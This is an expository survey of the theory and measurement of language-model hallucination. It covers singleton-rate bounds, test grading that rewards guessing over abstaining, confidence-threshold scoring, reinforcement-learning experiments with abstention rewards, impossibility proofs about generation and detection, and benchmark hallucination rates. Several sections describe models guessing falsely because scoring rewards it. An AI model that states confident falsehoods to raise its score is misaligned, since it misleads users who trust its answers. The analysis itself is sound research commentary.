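Kalai and colleagues model such "arbitrary facts" by assuming that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. Each of the $N$ training examples contains either the correct answer to a question or an abstention. They call a question a singleton if exactly one example answers it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by $N$.

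This rate comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has noted 200 birds, and ten of them are of species she has seen only once. The Good–Turing method puts the chance that her next bird will be of a new species at 10/200, or 5%. If she keeps seeing new species, there are probably more she hasn't seen. In the same way, many birthdays that appear only once in a text suggest that many others don't appear at all.

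The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* rests on a neat observation. Training can't depend on a birthday that never appears in the text, so one may imagine that nature picks that date after training has finished. The classifier can then do no better than a coin toss on it. This makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ at least about half the probability of the unseen facts. Doubling it, as the first theorem does, gives that whole probability, which the singleton rate estimates. With at least 99% probability,

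$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, 364 for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues put this informally: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The formula gives slightly less. With a billion training examples and $\delta$ at zero it gives 19%, with a million it gives 8%, and with ten thousand it gives nothing.

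Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated program that memorises every answer it has seen, guesses at random on unseen questions, and abstains as often as the training text does. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. The program gets every singleton right and makes its errors on facts missing from the training text, so the singletons needn't be the facts that a model gets wrong.

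*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already linked Good–Turing estimation to hallucination, but its model had no prompts and no way to abstain. The newer result includes both, and it implies that adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not stop a base model from hallucinating. Such examples teach the model how often to abstain, but not on which questions. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination.

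Besides missing facts, a poor representation of the problem can cause a high $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Old "trigram" models, for example, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A modern example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

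This breadth is also the account's main weakness. $E$ can be any set of strings, so the first theorem applies to misspellings and miscounted letters as much as to invented birthdays, and confidence plays no part in it. Kalai and colleagues present the breadth as an advantage, because decades of research on classification then carry over to language models. But it is hard to say what pattern of errors would count against a theory that allows for missing facts, poor models, computationally hard problems, unusual prompts and bad data. For example, book and article references tend to appear many times in print, so few should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model could be to blame, which may be right, but the singleton rate didn't predict these errors.

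The rewording tests by Kim and colleagues suggest a similar gap. When a new wording produced the right answer, the model probably had the fact, so the fact's absence from the training text can't explain the earlier error.

Nobody can list every plausible error, so nobody can compute $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for a real model. The theorems explain why a base model trained on perfect data should still make errors, and why these should cluster on rare and patternless facts. They don't predict which answers will be wrong, and only someone who could count facts in the training data could compute the singleton rate.

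### How ordinary grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle remove the errors that pretraining leaves, by teaching a model to abstain when it doesn't know a fact. Kalai and colleagues think the way people grade models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Abstaining therefore always earns zero, while any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average. A model that guesses at 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know can expect to gain two or three points and make more than 990 false statements, which don't lower its score.

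The same reasoning applies to a model with a search engine, because guessing still pays whenever the search comes back empty.

To see how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, and a fair answer with some hallucinations would probably score 5 or 6.

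OpenAI's data on two of its own models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first two rows below are from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint. The others are from a re-run in the *Nature* article.

| Model and conditions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, OpenAI's post | 24% | 75% | 1% |
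| gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's post | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, re-run, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, re-run, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, re-run, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, re-run, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would put o4-mini first in the original comparison, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. In the last two rows, where both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower score in the ordinary test came from abstaining, not from knowing less. It also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it gave about 6 more correct answers per hundred questions and 56 more wrong ones. Only about one in ten of these extra answers was right, compared with more than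 four in ten of the answers it gave without that instruction.

The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini shows that scoring by accuracy favours a model that guesses, but not that such scoring made o4-mini guess, since the models belong to different generations and differ in many other ways. If anything, GPT-5-mini is evidence that leaderboards don't constrain developers very much, because OpenAI trained and released it while those leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining.

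### Making the price of an error explicit

Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. The prompt asks the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model believes its answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

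$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 version gives the cost as 2, an apparent slip, since its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure expects $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ points from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure expects $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points, so it should answer.

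| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% belief | Expected score at 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in several school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated to the model and should apply to the main tests instead of a few special ones. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best under some penalties and a model that abstains rarely scores best under others. Stating it allows a single model to score best under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains. The first version of the paper calls this "behavioural calibration", and the second calls questions with a stated rule "open rubric".

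For the *Nature* article, they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no rule stated, the remedy reduced wrong answers from all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who judged the remedy only by accuracy would have dropped it. With the rule stated, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty they tried.

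That last result is less impressive at a penalty of zero than it sounds. Abstaining is pointless there, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, which would probably help under almost any scoring. At higher penalties they used the same remedy as before, and those results do support the claim.

Stating the rule also helped without the remedy, raising GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. But the models adjusted far too little to higher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The remaining possibility is to train a model under the rule rather than only state it.

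### Training under the new scoring

Researchers have tried this with reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that makes higher-scoring replies more probable.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the proposal almost word for word. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Each prompt contained Kalai and colleagues' scoring instruction with a random threshold, and the reward followed that instruction. The method didn't work on a set of competition problems, where the model abstained about as often at low thresholds as at high ones, and too often at a threshold of zero, where it should always answer. Wu and colleagues thought the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

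They had more success when the model stated a confidence $c$ with each answer and an outside rule compared $c$ with the threshold. One of their rewards is $2c-c^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 points if it states 60% but only 0.27 if it states 90%, and its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. On hard mathematics problems, letting the model abstain in this way improved its ratio of right to wrong answers by more than GPT-5's. This setting favoured the small model, which had trained on mathematics for this purpose. More surprisingly, its stated confidence on SimpleQA was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had trained on no such questions and got far fewer of them right. That fits OpenAI's remark that it can be easier for a small model to recognise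 its limits. For example, a model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge whether it has enough to answer.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific reason for the failure. Wu and colleagues had used a common algorithm called GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has six abstentions and two wrong answers. A wrong answer scores −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9, but after the division it counts as −1.73 in both cases. This removes the difference in penalty that was supposed to teach the model about the threshold. The difference partly survives only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong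 answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. The penalty then grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few high-threshold questions can dominate the training. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down all rewards at high thresholds during training. Multiplying every reward at a given threshold by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than not answering.

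He and colleagues trained two base models, with about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 examples, half of them mathematics and half general-knowledge questions. On eight test sets, the smaller model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% as the stated threshold went from 0.1 to 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the threshold again had no effect, which is good evidence that the division was the cause. With abstention switched off, the smaller model was slightly less accurate than after ordinary training, getting 57.4% of all the test questions right instead of 58.2%.

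The model did respond to the threshold, but at the highest target, 90%, it reached only 81%. The averages also hide a bad result on obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, the smaller model could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly, so it should have abstained on nearly all of them at any substantial threshold. Its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target, hardly better than the 39 points after ordinary training. It abstained more than before, but still scored worse than if it had always abstained. He and colleagues say that errors on such questions often reflect missing knowledge, which leaves less room for the threshold to separate solvable questions from unsolvable ones. But these are the kind of arbitrary facts that the singleton theorem covers, where abstention would help most.

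Other groups avoid using many thresholds by fixing the penalty for wrong answers in advance. According to He and colleagues, TruthRL uses a penalty of 1 for every question, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

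The size of the reward matters because a model can learn to abstain on everything. Once all its replies to a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so comparing them gives no signal for changing the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse in training with error penalties. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, adjusts the reward to prevent it. Abstaining earns more on questions the model is unlikely to get right, and a further penalty discourages a shift towards abstaining on everything.

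### How far incentives explain the problem

Training experiments are the best evidence on whether hallucinations persist because of bad incentives, and so far they partly support that explanation. Changing the reward changed how often models abstained. But Wu and colleagues' model was trained with exactly the incentives that Kalai and colleagues recommend and still did not adjust to the threshold, because of a detail in the training algorithm. Even after He and colleagues corrected that detail, their models kept guessing at obscure facts. Better scoring therefore looks necessary for a developer who would otherwise optimize for accuracy, but it isn't enough. The incentive argument was also never meant to explain errors in base models, which occur before any grading.

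Kalai and colleagues argue that remedies already exist and that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting them. This claim is narrower than the phrase "evaluations cause hallucinations" suggests. Their four-model test supports it as far as the scores go, but neither a proof nor a test on SimpleQA can show whether developers reject remedies for that reason.

Users may reward guessing even if every leaderboard stops doing so. Someone who asks which river flows through Braunschweig may well prefer a chatbot that always names one to a chatbot that declines half the time. Kalai and colleagues don't test this, but they concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to real use. They also concede that correct, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A person in doubt might say "probably the Oker", leave out the detail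 they were unsure of, or ask what the question meant.

They reply to the worry about users that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes, and that a stated threshold lets someone choose it. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. The tourist office could set the threshold in the chatbot's instructions at 0.5 for river names and 0.95 for the time of the last train. Judging by the scores from February 2026, the models would still have guessed too often about train times.

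## Proofs about variety, stored answers and automatic detection

The bound in the previous section applies to models whose probabilities match the source of their training text. Other proofs drop that condition and cover any program, even one with unlimited time and computing power. They concern what a program has to give up to stop making errors, and whether a second program could detect those errors.

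### Generation as a game

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) treats generation as a game between two players. A "language" here is any set of strings. One can read each string as a statement and each language as the set of statements that are true in some possible world.

Two players, an adversary and a generator, have the same numbered list of candidate languages. The list may be infinite, and each language contains infinitely many strings. The adversary secretly picks a language $K$ from the list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every string in $K$ must appear eventually. After each revealed string, the generator outputs a string. The generator wins if, from some step onwards, every string it outputs belongs to $K$ and has not already been revealed. It gets no feedback on its outputs and never sees a string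 labelled as wrong.

Mark Gold introduced an older game in 1967, in which the second player has to name $K$. Gold proved that this is impossible even for some simple families of languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families allow it, and few interesting ones do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation, by contrast, is possible for every numbered list of candidates.

A toy family shows the difference. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number, the set of everything except that number. (*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses this family with negative numbers included.) The generator can win by always outputting one more than the largest number revealed. If the missing number is 51, this is wrong only while the largest revealed number is 50. But the generator can't tell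 which candidate is $K$. If the adversary has revealed a million numbers but skipped 51, then 51 may be missing from $K$, or the adversary may reveal it later.

In the general method, the generator looks at the first $t$ candidates at step $t$ and discards any that lack a revealed string. Of the remaining languages, it keeps each one that is contained in every remaining language before it on the list. Each language it keeps therefore contains the next one kept, and the generator outputs a new string from the last.

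This works because $K$ is somewhere on the list. The generator discards each earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of $K$ once the adversary reveals a string that the candidate lacks. After that, $K$ is one of the nested candidates, and the smallest of them is either $K$ or a part of $K$. The generator can't tell when it has reached this point, so it has to keep moving to smaller candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that its early outputs can fall outside $K$ and its later ones may come from an ever sparser part of $K$. They left open whether every successful method has to lose variety like this.

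### Why full variety brings errors back

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that for many families it does. A generator's range is the set of strings it could output after the examples it has seen. The generator is consistent if its range eventually contains only unseen strings from $K$, and it has breadth if its range eventually contains all of them. If it had both properties, its range would eventually equal the unseen part of $K$.

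Suppose a generator could do this for the all-but-one family. The adversary reveals 2, 3, 4 and so on, as though 1 were missing. If this continued forever, 1 would be the missing number, so the generator must drop 1 from its range at some step. Say it does so when the adversary reaches 50. The adversary then reveals 1, skips 51, and continues with 52 and 53. The generator must eventually drop 51, and the adversary then reveals 51 and skips another number.

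Every number that the adversary skips in one round appears in the next, so $K$ is the full set of positive numbers. But in every round the generator excludes a valid number it hasn't seen, so its range never settles on the full set. A generator that never excludes a number also fails, because if 51 is not in $K$, it still stays in the generator's range for ever.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved the same for every family in which no method can identify $K$ from examples. Their proof covers any generator for which a program can decide whether a given string is in the generator's range. This includes any generator that writes one token at a time with finite computation per token, even if it calls a code interpreter. The proof works because a range that exactly matched $K$ could be used to identify $K$. They also proved the result for randomly drawn examples, so it doesn't depend on an adversary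 choosing them. Charikar and Pabbaraju then found a family on which every generator fails, with no condition on the generator's range.

The impossibility result does not rule out every form of variety. In the all-but-one family, a program that ignores the adversary and counts 1, 2, 3 and so on makes at most one error and eventually outputs every valid number. Charikar and Pabbaraju call this exhaustive generation. It avoids the impossibility because its definition includes everything the program has already output, even strings from before it stopped making errors. For some other families, even exhaustive generation is impossible. One such family contains the set of all integers and, for each integer $i$, the set of integers from $-i$ upwards. A generator that keeps outputting lower numbers will make infinitely many errors if the set has a lowest number. If it stops going lower, it will miss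 infinitely many valid numbers when the set is all the integers.

Labelled errors remove the conflict between consistency and breadth. If the adversary must go through all possible strings and mark each as inside or outside $K$, a generator can achieve both for every numbered list. In the all-but-one family, the generator can assume that nothing is missing until it sees a number marked as wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for post-training with human feedback, which also supplies examples of bad output.

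### Programs that avoid errors by giving something up

A program can still be error-free despite these proofs, for example if it always says "I don't know" or only recites true training text. The stored-answer program that Kalai and colleagues describe is more useful, because it has both a database and a calculator and declines only the questions that neither can answer. The proofs don't apply to these three programs because each fails to meet at least one of the proofs' requirements.

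| Requirement | Always "I don't know" | Recites training text | Database and calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| New valid strings for ever (Kleinberg and Mullainathan) | Fails once the adversary reveals that sentence | Fails | Meets it, through new sums |
| Every unseen valid string in range (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Probabilities that match the source of the training text (Kalai and colleagues) | Fails | Fails, by the probability of the unseen text | Fails |

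The calculator's success in the first row shows that a machine can win the generation game with far less ability than a language model has. There are infinitely many true sums, and they are presumably true in every candidate world, so a machine that adds numbers forever would win.

The reciting program fails the third requirement. The mismatch term $\delta$ in the previous section's bound is measured against the source of the training text, which includes documents missing from the training set. If these unseen documents have 20% of the total probability, the reciting program moves that 20% to documents it has seen. This makes $\delta$ 0.20, provided the program gives each seen document a probability above the bound's threshold. The bound on the error rate would be nearly 20% without $\delta$, and subtracting $\delta$ reduces it to nothing.

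The database's mismatch comes from abstaining, as it does for a model that always says "I don't know". A database that covers 300 questions about Braunschweig might decline very few of a tourist's questions but nearly all of a historian's. The proofs apply equally to both cases, because they depend only on the database's variety being incomplete.

The proofs also assume that the stored answers are true and, in the basic game, that there are no questions, so the entry about the Oker is a valid string even if a visitor asked about Bremen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan have a version with prompts, in which the output must be a valid continuation of what the user wrote, so returning the wrong entry could count as an error.

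### The diagonal argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach what sounds like a much stronger conclusion, that every language model hallucinates, whatever its design or training data. In their formal world, each question $s$ has exactly one right answer, $f(s)$. A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from $f$.

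The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number the models and the questions, and write down every model's answer to every question. The top left corner of the table might look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
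| Right answer $f$ | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The answers on the diagonal are 4, 2 and 3. Adding one to each gives the bottom row, which the proof defines as the correct answers. Model 0 is then wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on. Xu and colleagues treat each stage of a model's training as a separate row, so further training doesn't help. The argument works for any list of models that a program can generate, which includes all language models in use.

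The proof starts with a set of models and then constructs a truth $f$ that contradicts them. It doesn't show that every model must get some facts about rivers or birthdays wrong. If $f$ is ordinary addition, for example, a correct adding program matches it everywhere.

The definition is also unusually strict. "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be the one right answer, and so does a correct answer in different words. By this standard the database with a calculator hallucinates, as does a fixed answer set, since both are computable functions and could be rows in the table. Kalavasis and colleagues object that demanding an exact match with an unknown function makes impossibility much easier to prove. For example, a model that has seen the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s can't know the next digit if both continuations are allowed. (They describe the possible functions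 as uncountable, but Xu and colleagues restrict the truth to computable functions, which are countable. The objection survives without that detail.)

Xu and colleagues recognise that one wrong answer per model might be negligible. They therefore prove a second theorem, in which the correct answer $f(s_i)$ differs from the answers of models 0 to $i$. Model $k$ is then wrong on question $k$ and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

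Proving that a model gets infinitely many questions wrong doesn't establish how often it makes errors. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, and a model could get all of them wrong without any user noticing. If the proof numbers both models and questions from shortest to longest, a ten-gigabyte model comes after all the smaller ones. Its number is therefore astronomically high, and the question with that number is itself roughly ten gigabytes long or longer. The proof doesn't guarantee an error on any earlier question. Someone could put the same model first in the list and make it fail on question 0, but only by changing which answers count as correct.

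*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem and strengthens it by showing that every model errs infinitely often on the same set of acceptable answers, but argues that such errors can still be too rare to matter. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes instead that the infinite number of errors makes hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional". This doesn't follow, because the number of questions a model gets wrong doesn't determine how likely a user is to ask one of them.

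*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the diagonal argument to models that give probabilities. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. No person could comply with the equivalent request either, and failing to comply isn't the same as stating a falsehood.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that external aids such as RAG are indispensable because a model can't fully correct itself. Retrieval may well be a good idea, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer a model with retrieval to one without it. A model combined with a search program and a fixed collection of documents is also a computable function, so the diagonal argument applies to it too.

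### Detecting errors from correct examples

Even if a generator can't avoid errors without losing variety, a separate program might still detect them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, using a version of Gold's game. The adversary again reveals the strings of $K$ one by one. The detector can check whether the model can output any given string, and after each step it reports whether the model can output anything outside $K$. It succeeds if its reports are all correct from some step onwards.

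They proved that a detector exists for exactly those families in which $K$ can be identified. One direction is straightforward, because a detector can identify $K$ and then search the possible strings for one that the model can output but $K$ doesn't contain.

The other direction uses the detector to find $K$. Candidates that lack a revealed string are easy to rule out, but those that contain all of $K$ and more never conflict with the examples. So one runs the detector on each candidate as though it were a model. The detector eventually flags the oversized ones as hallucinating, and the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is $K$.

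The all-but-one family again shows what goes wrong. Suppose a model can output every positive number. The adversary reveals 2, 3, 4 and so on until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because $K$ might be missing 1. The adversary then reveals 1, skips a later number, and continues until the detector reports another hallucination. The adversary repeats this forever, eventually revealing every number, so $K$ is the full set. The detector therefore keeps reporting hallucinations even though the model never hallucinated.

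(The paper's own illustration is mistaken. It gives the multiples of an unknown number as a family with no detector, but the smallest number revealed so far is eventually the unknown number itself, so a detector does exist. The theorem isn't affected.)

Detection is possible for every family when errors are labelled. The adversary now goes through all possible strings and labels each as true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a string labelled false that the model can produce. Any falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear on the list.

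Karbasi and colleagues connect this with the usefulness of expert feedback in practice, and the contrast between the two results suggests that correct text alone is poor material for training a detector. But the positive result is as idealised as the negative one, because it assumes that every possible string eventually appears in the list with a correct label. Until the list reaches a falsehood that the model can produce, the detector reports no hallucination. The paper leaves open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can cope with mistaken labels.

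The impossibility theorem is also about deciding whether a model with an unlimited range of answers could ever err, which isn't the task most people have in mind. For a single answer, a trivial method works in the limit for every family. It calls the answer a hallucination until the adversary reveals it, and sound afterwards. The same method works for any finite set of answers, including a fixed answer set. It is useless to a visitor waiting for a reply, because it rejects every true statement that the adversary hasn't revealed yet. Still, it shows that the theorem doesn't rule out detectors that score individual answers, and the theorem doesn't rule out detectors that are right 90% of the time either.

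### From unlimited time to real systems

These proofs are most useful for refuting guarantees. Suppose a company claims that its training method, using only correct text, will produce a model with complete variety and no errors, whatever the truth turns out to be. Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem refutes this claim without any testing, and a larger model or more text wouldn't make it true. The proofs also show that labelled errors or a narrower set of possible worlds would help. If the list of candidates is finite, for example, someone can eventually name $K$, which removes both the conflict over variety and the obstacle to detection.

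The proofs are much less informative about how a particular model behaves. One reason is that Kalavasis and colleagues define errors by range, meaning the set of strings a model can output. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without a cut-off a language model can output any string, true or false. By definition, it then has full breadth and hallucinates, whether it makes an error in every second answer or once in a billion years.

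Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator stops making errors after finitely many steps, but an adversary can delay that point for an arbitrarily long time by presenting the examples in an awkward order. With Charikar and Pabbaraju's method, the number of distinct examples needed depends on the language and not on the order, but the method requires more information about the candidate languages than whether a given string belongs to a given language. Kalavasis and colleagues show that when examples are drawn at random, the chance of an invalid output can fall exponentially as they accumulate. The speed depends on the unknown distribution, though, so nobody can use this result to calculate how many examples a real model would need.

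Recent work has begun to replace the all-or-nothing definitions with rates. Kleinberg and Wei showed in 2025 that a generator can eventually avoid all errors and still cover a substantial fraction of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that how much more variety a generator gains by tolerating errors depends entirely on the family of languages. In one family, hallucinating more never increases the share of the language that the generator covers. For any error rate above zero, there is another family in which a generator can succeed at that rate but not at a lower one. The languages in a family of this second kind cannot be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method eventually makes no errors on any family that can be numbered this way.

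*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds deadlines, so a generator has to produce the more important strings early. Error-free generation with this kind of variety is again impossible in general, but a generator can meet the deadlines with a low error rate. This is closer to the choice developers face, though the strings are still abstract and someone has to rank them by importance.

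None of these refinements changes what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the related framework of Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that the source of the training documents can contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct one about the river in a village too small to have an article.

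## Test-set measurements of how often models hallucinate

The proofs are of very little use for estimating how often a particular model hallucinates, so researchers measure it with tests. They ask the model a set of questions, grade its answers and report a percentage, which depends heavily on the denominator they use.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 40. Its hallucination rate is 10% of all the questions, 17% of the questions it attempted, or 20% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The table also includes the same model after it has learned the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, and OpenAI's SimpleQA figures for two of its own models.

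| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | As a share of attempts | As a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| Same model, knowing 20 more answers | 70 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 12.5% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |

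The right-hand column measures how often a model answers when it doesn't know the answer. This is worth measuring, but the rate means little without the model's accuracy. The example model learned 20 facts and made no new mistakes, yet its rate rose from 20% to 33% because there were fewer questions it didn't know. It now has the same rate as gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

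### Short questions with one right answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the right-hand column's definition. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presented the company's test of factual recall, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions. Partly correct answers, like abstentions, count in the denominator but not as hallucinations. The company also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals.

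In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, a different model leads on each of three measures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. The figures marked with an asterisk are inferred from the published ones, assuming that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits its range and zero point.

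| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high setting) | 54 | 59%* | 5%* | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum setting) | 46 | 68% | 22%* | 69%* |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high setting) | 46 or less* | under 50%* | 2% to 4%* | 4% |

Argon's accuracy must be below half, because with a 4% hallucination rate and a higher accuracy it would have been among the top three on net score. So it achieves its very low rate while declining, or only partly answering, at least half the questions. Someone who wants as many answers as possible would still choose Fable, and someone who acts on answers without checking them would probably choose one of the Gemini models. Carbon gets about 9 fewer questions right per hundred than Fable but about 17 fewer wrong, so a model can avoid most of its potential errors without giving up most of its correct answers.

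Earlier results were much worse. When the test launched in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. That means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate was 36% at the time.

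Most of the improvement on this kind of question is probably real, although scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores and so puts the newer models at a disadvantage. Models also don't seem to have simply memorised the questions that Artificial Analysis made public. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average and correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.991).

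The company's overall ranking of models now gives some credit for abstaining, unlike most of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues examined. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For the example model with 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 declined, replacing one abstention with a guess raises the combined score only if the guess has at least a 56% chance of being right, whereas under plain accuracy any chance would be enough. However, replacing an abstention with a correct answer still raises the hallucination rate, because it shrinks the denominator. At Fable's figures, this increase would roughly cancel out the gain in accuracy, so the combined score would barely change.

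### Long answers with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations that require long explanations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Half the questions about research papers concern papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half concern papers with 5 to 30. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

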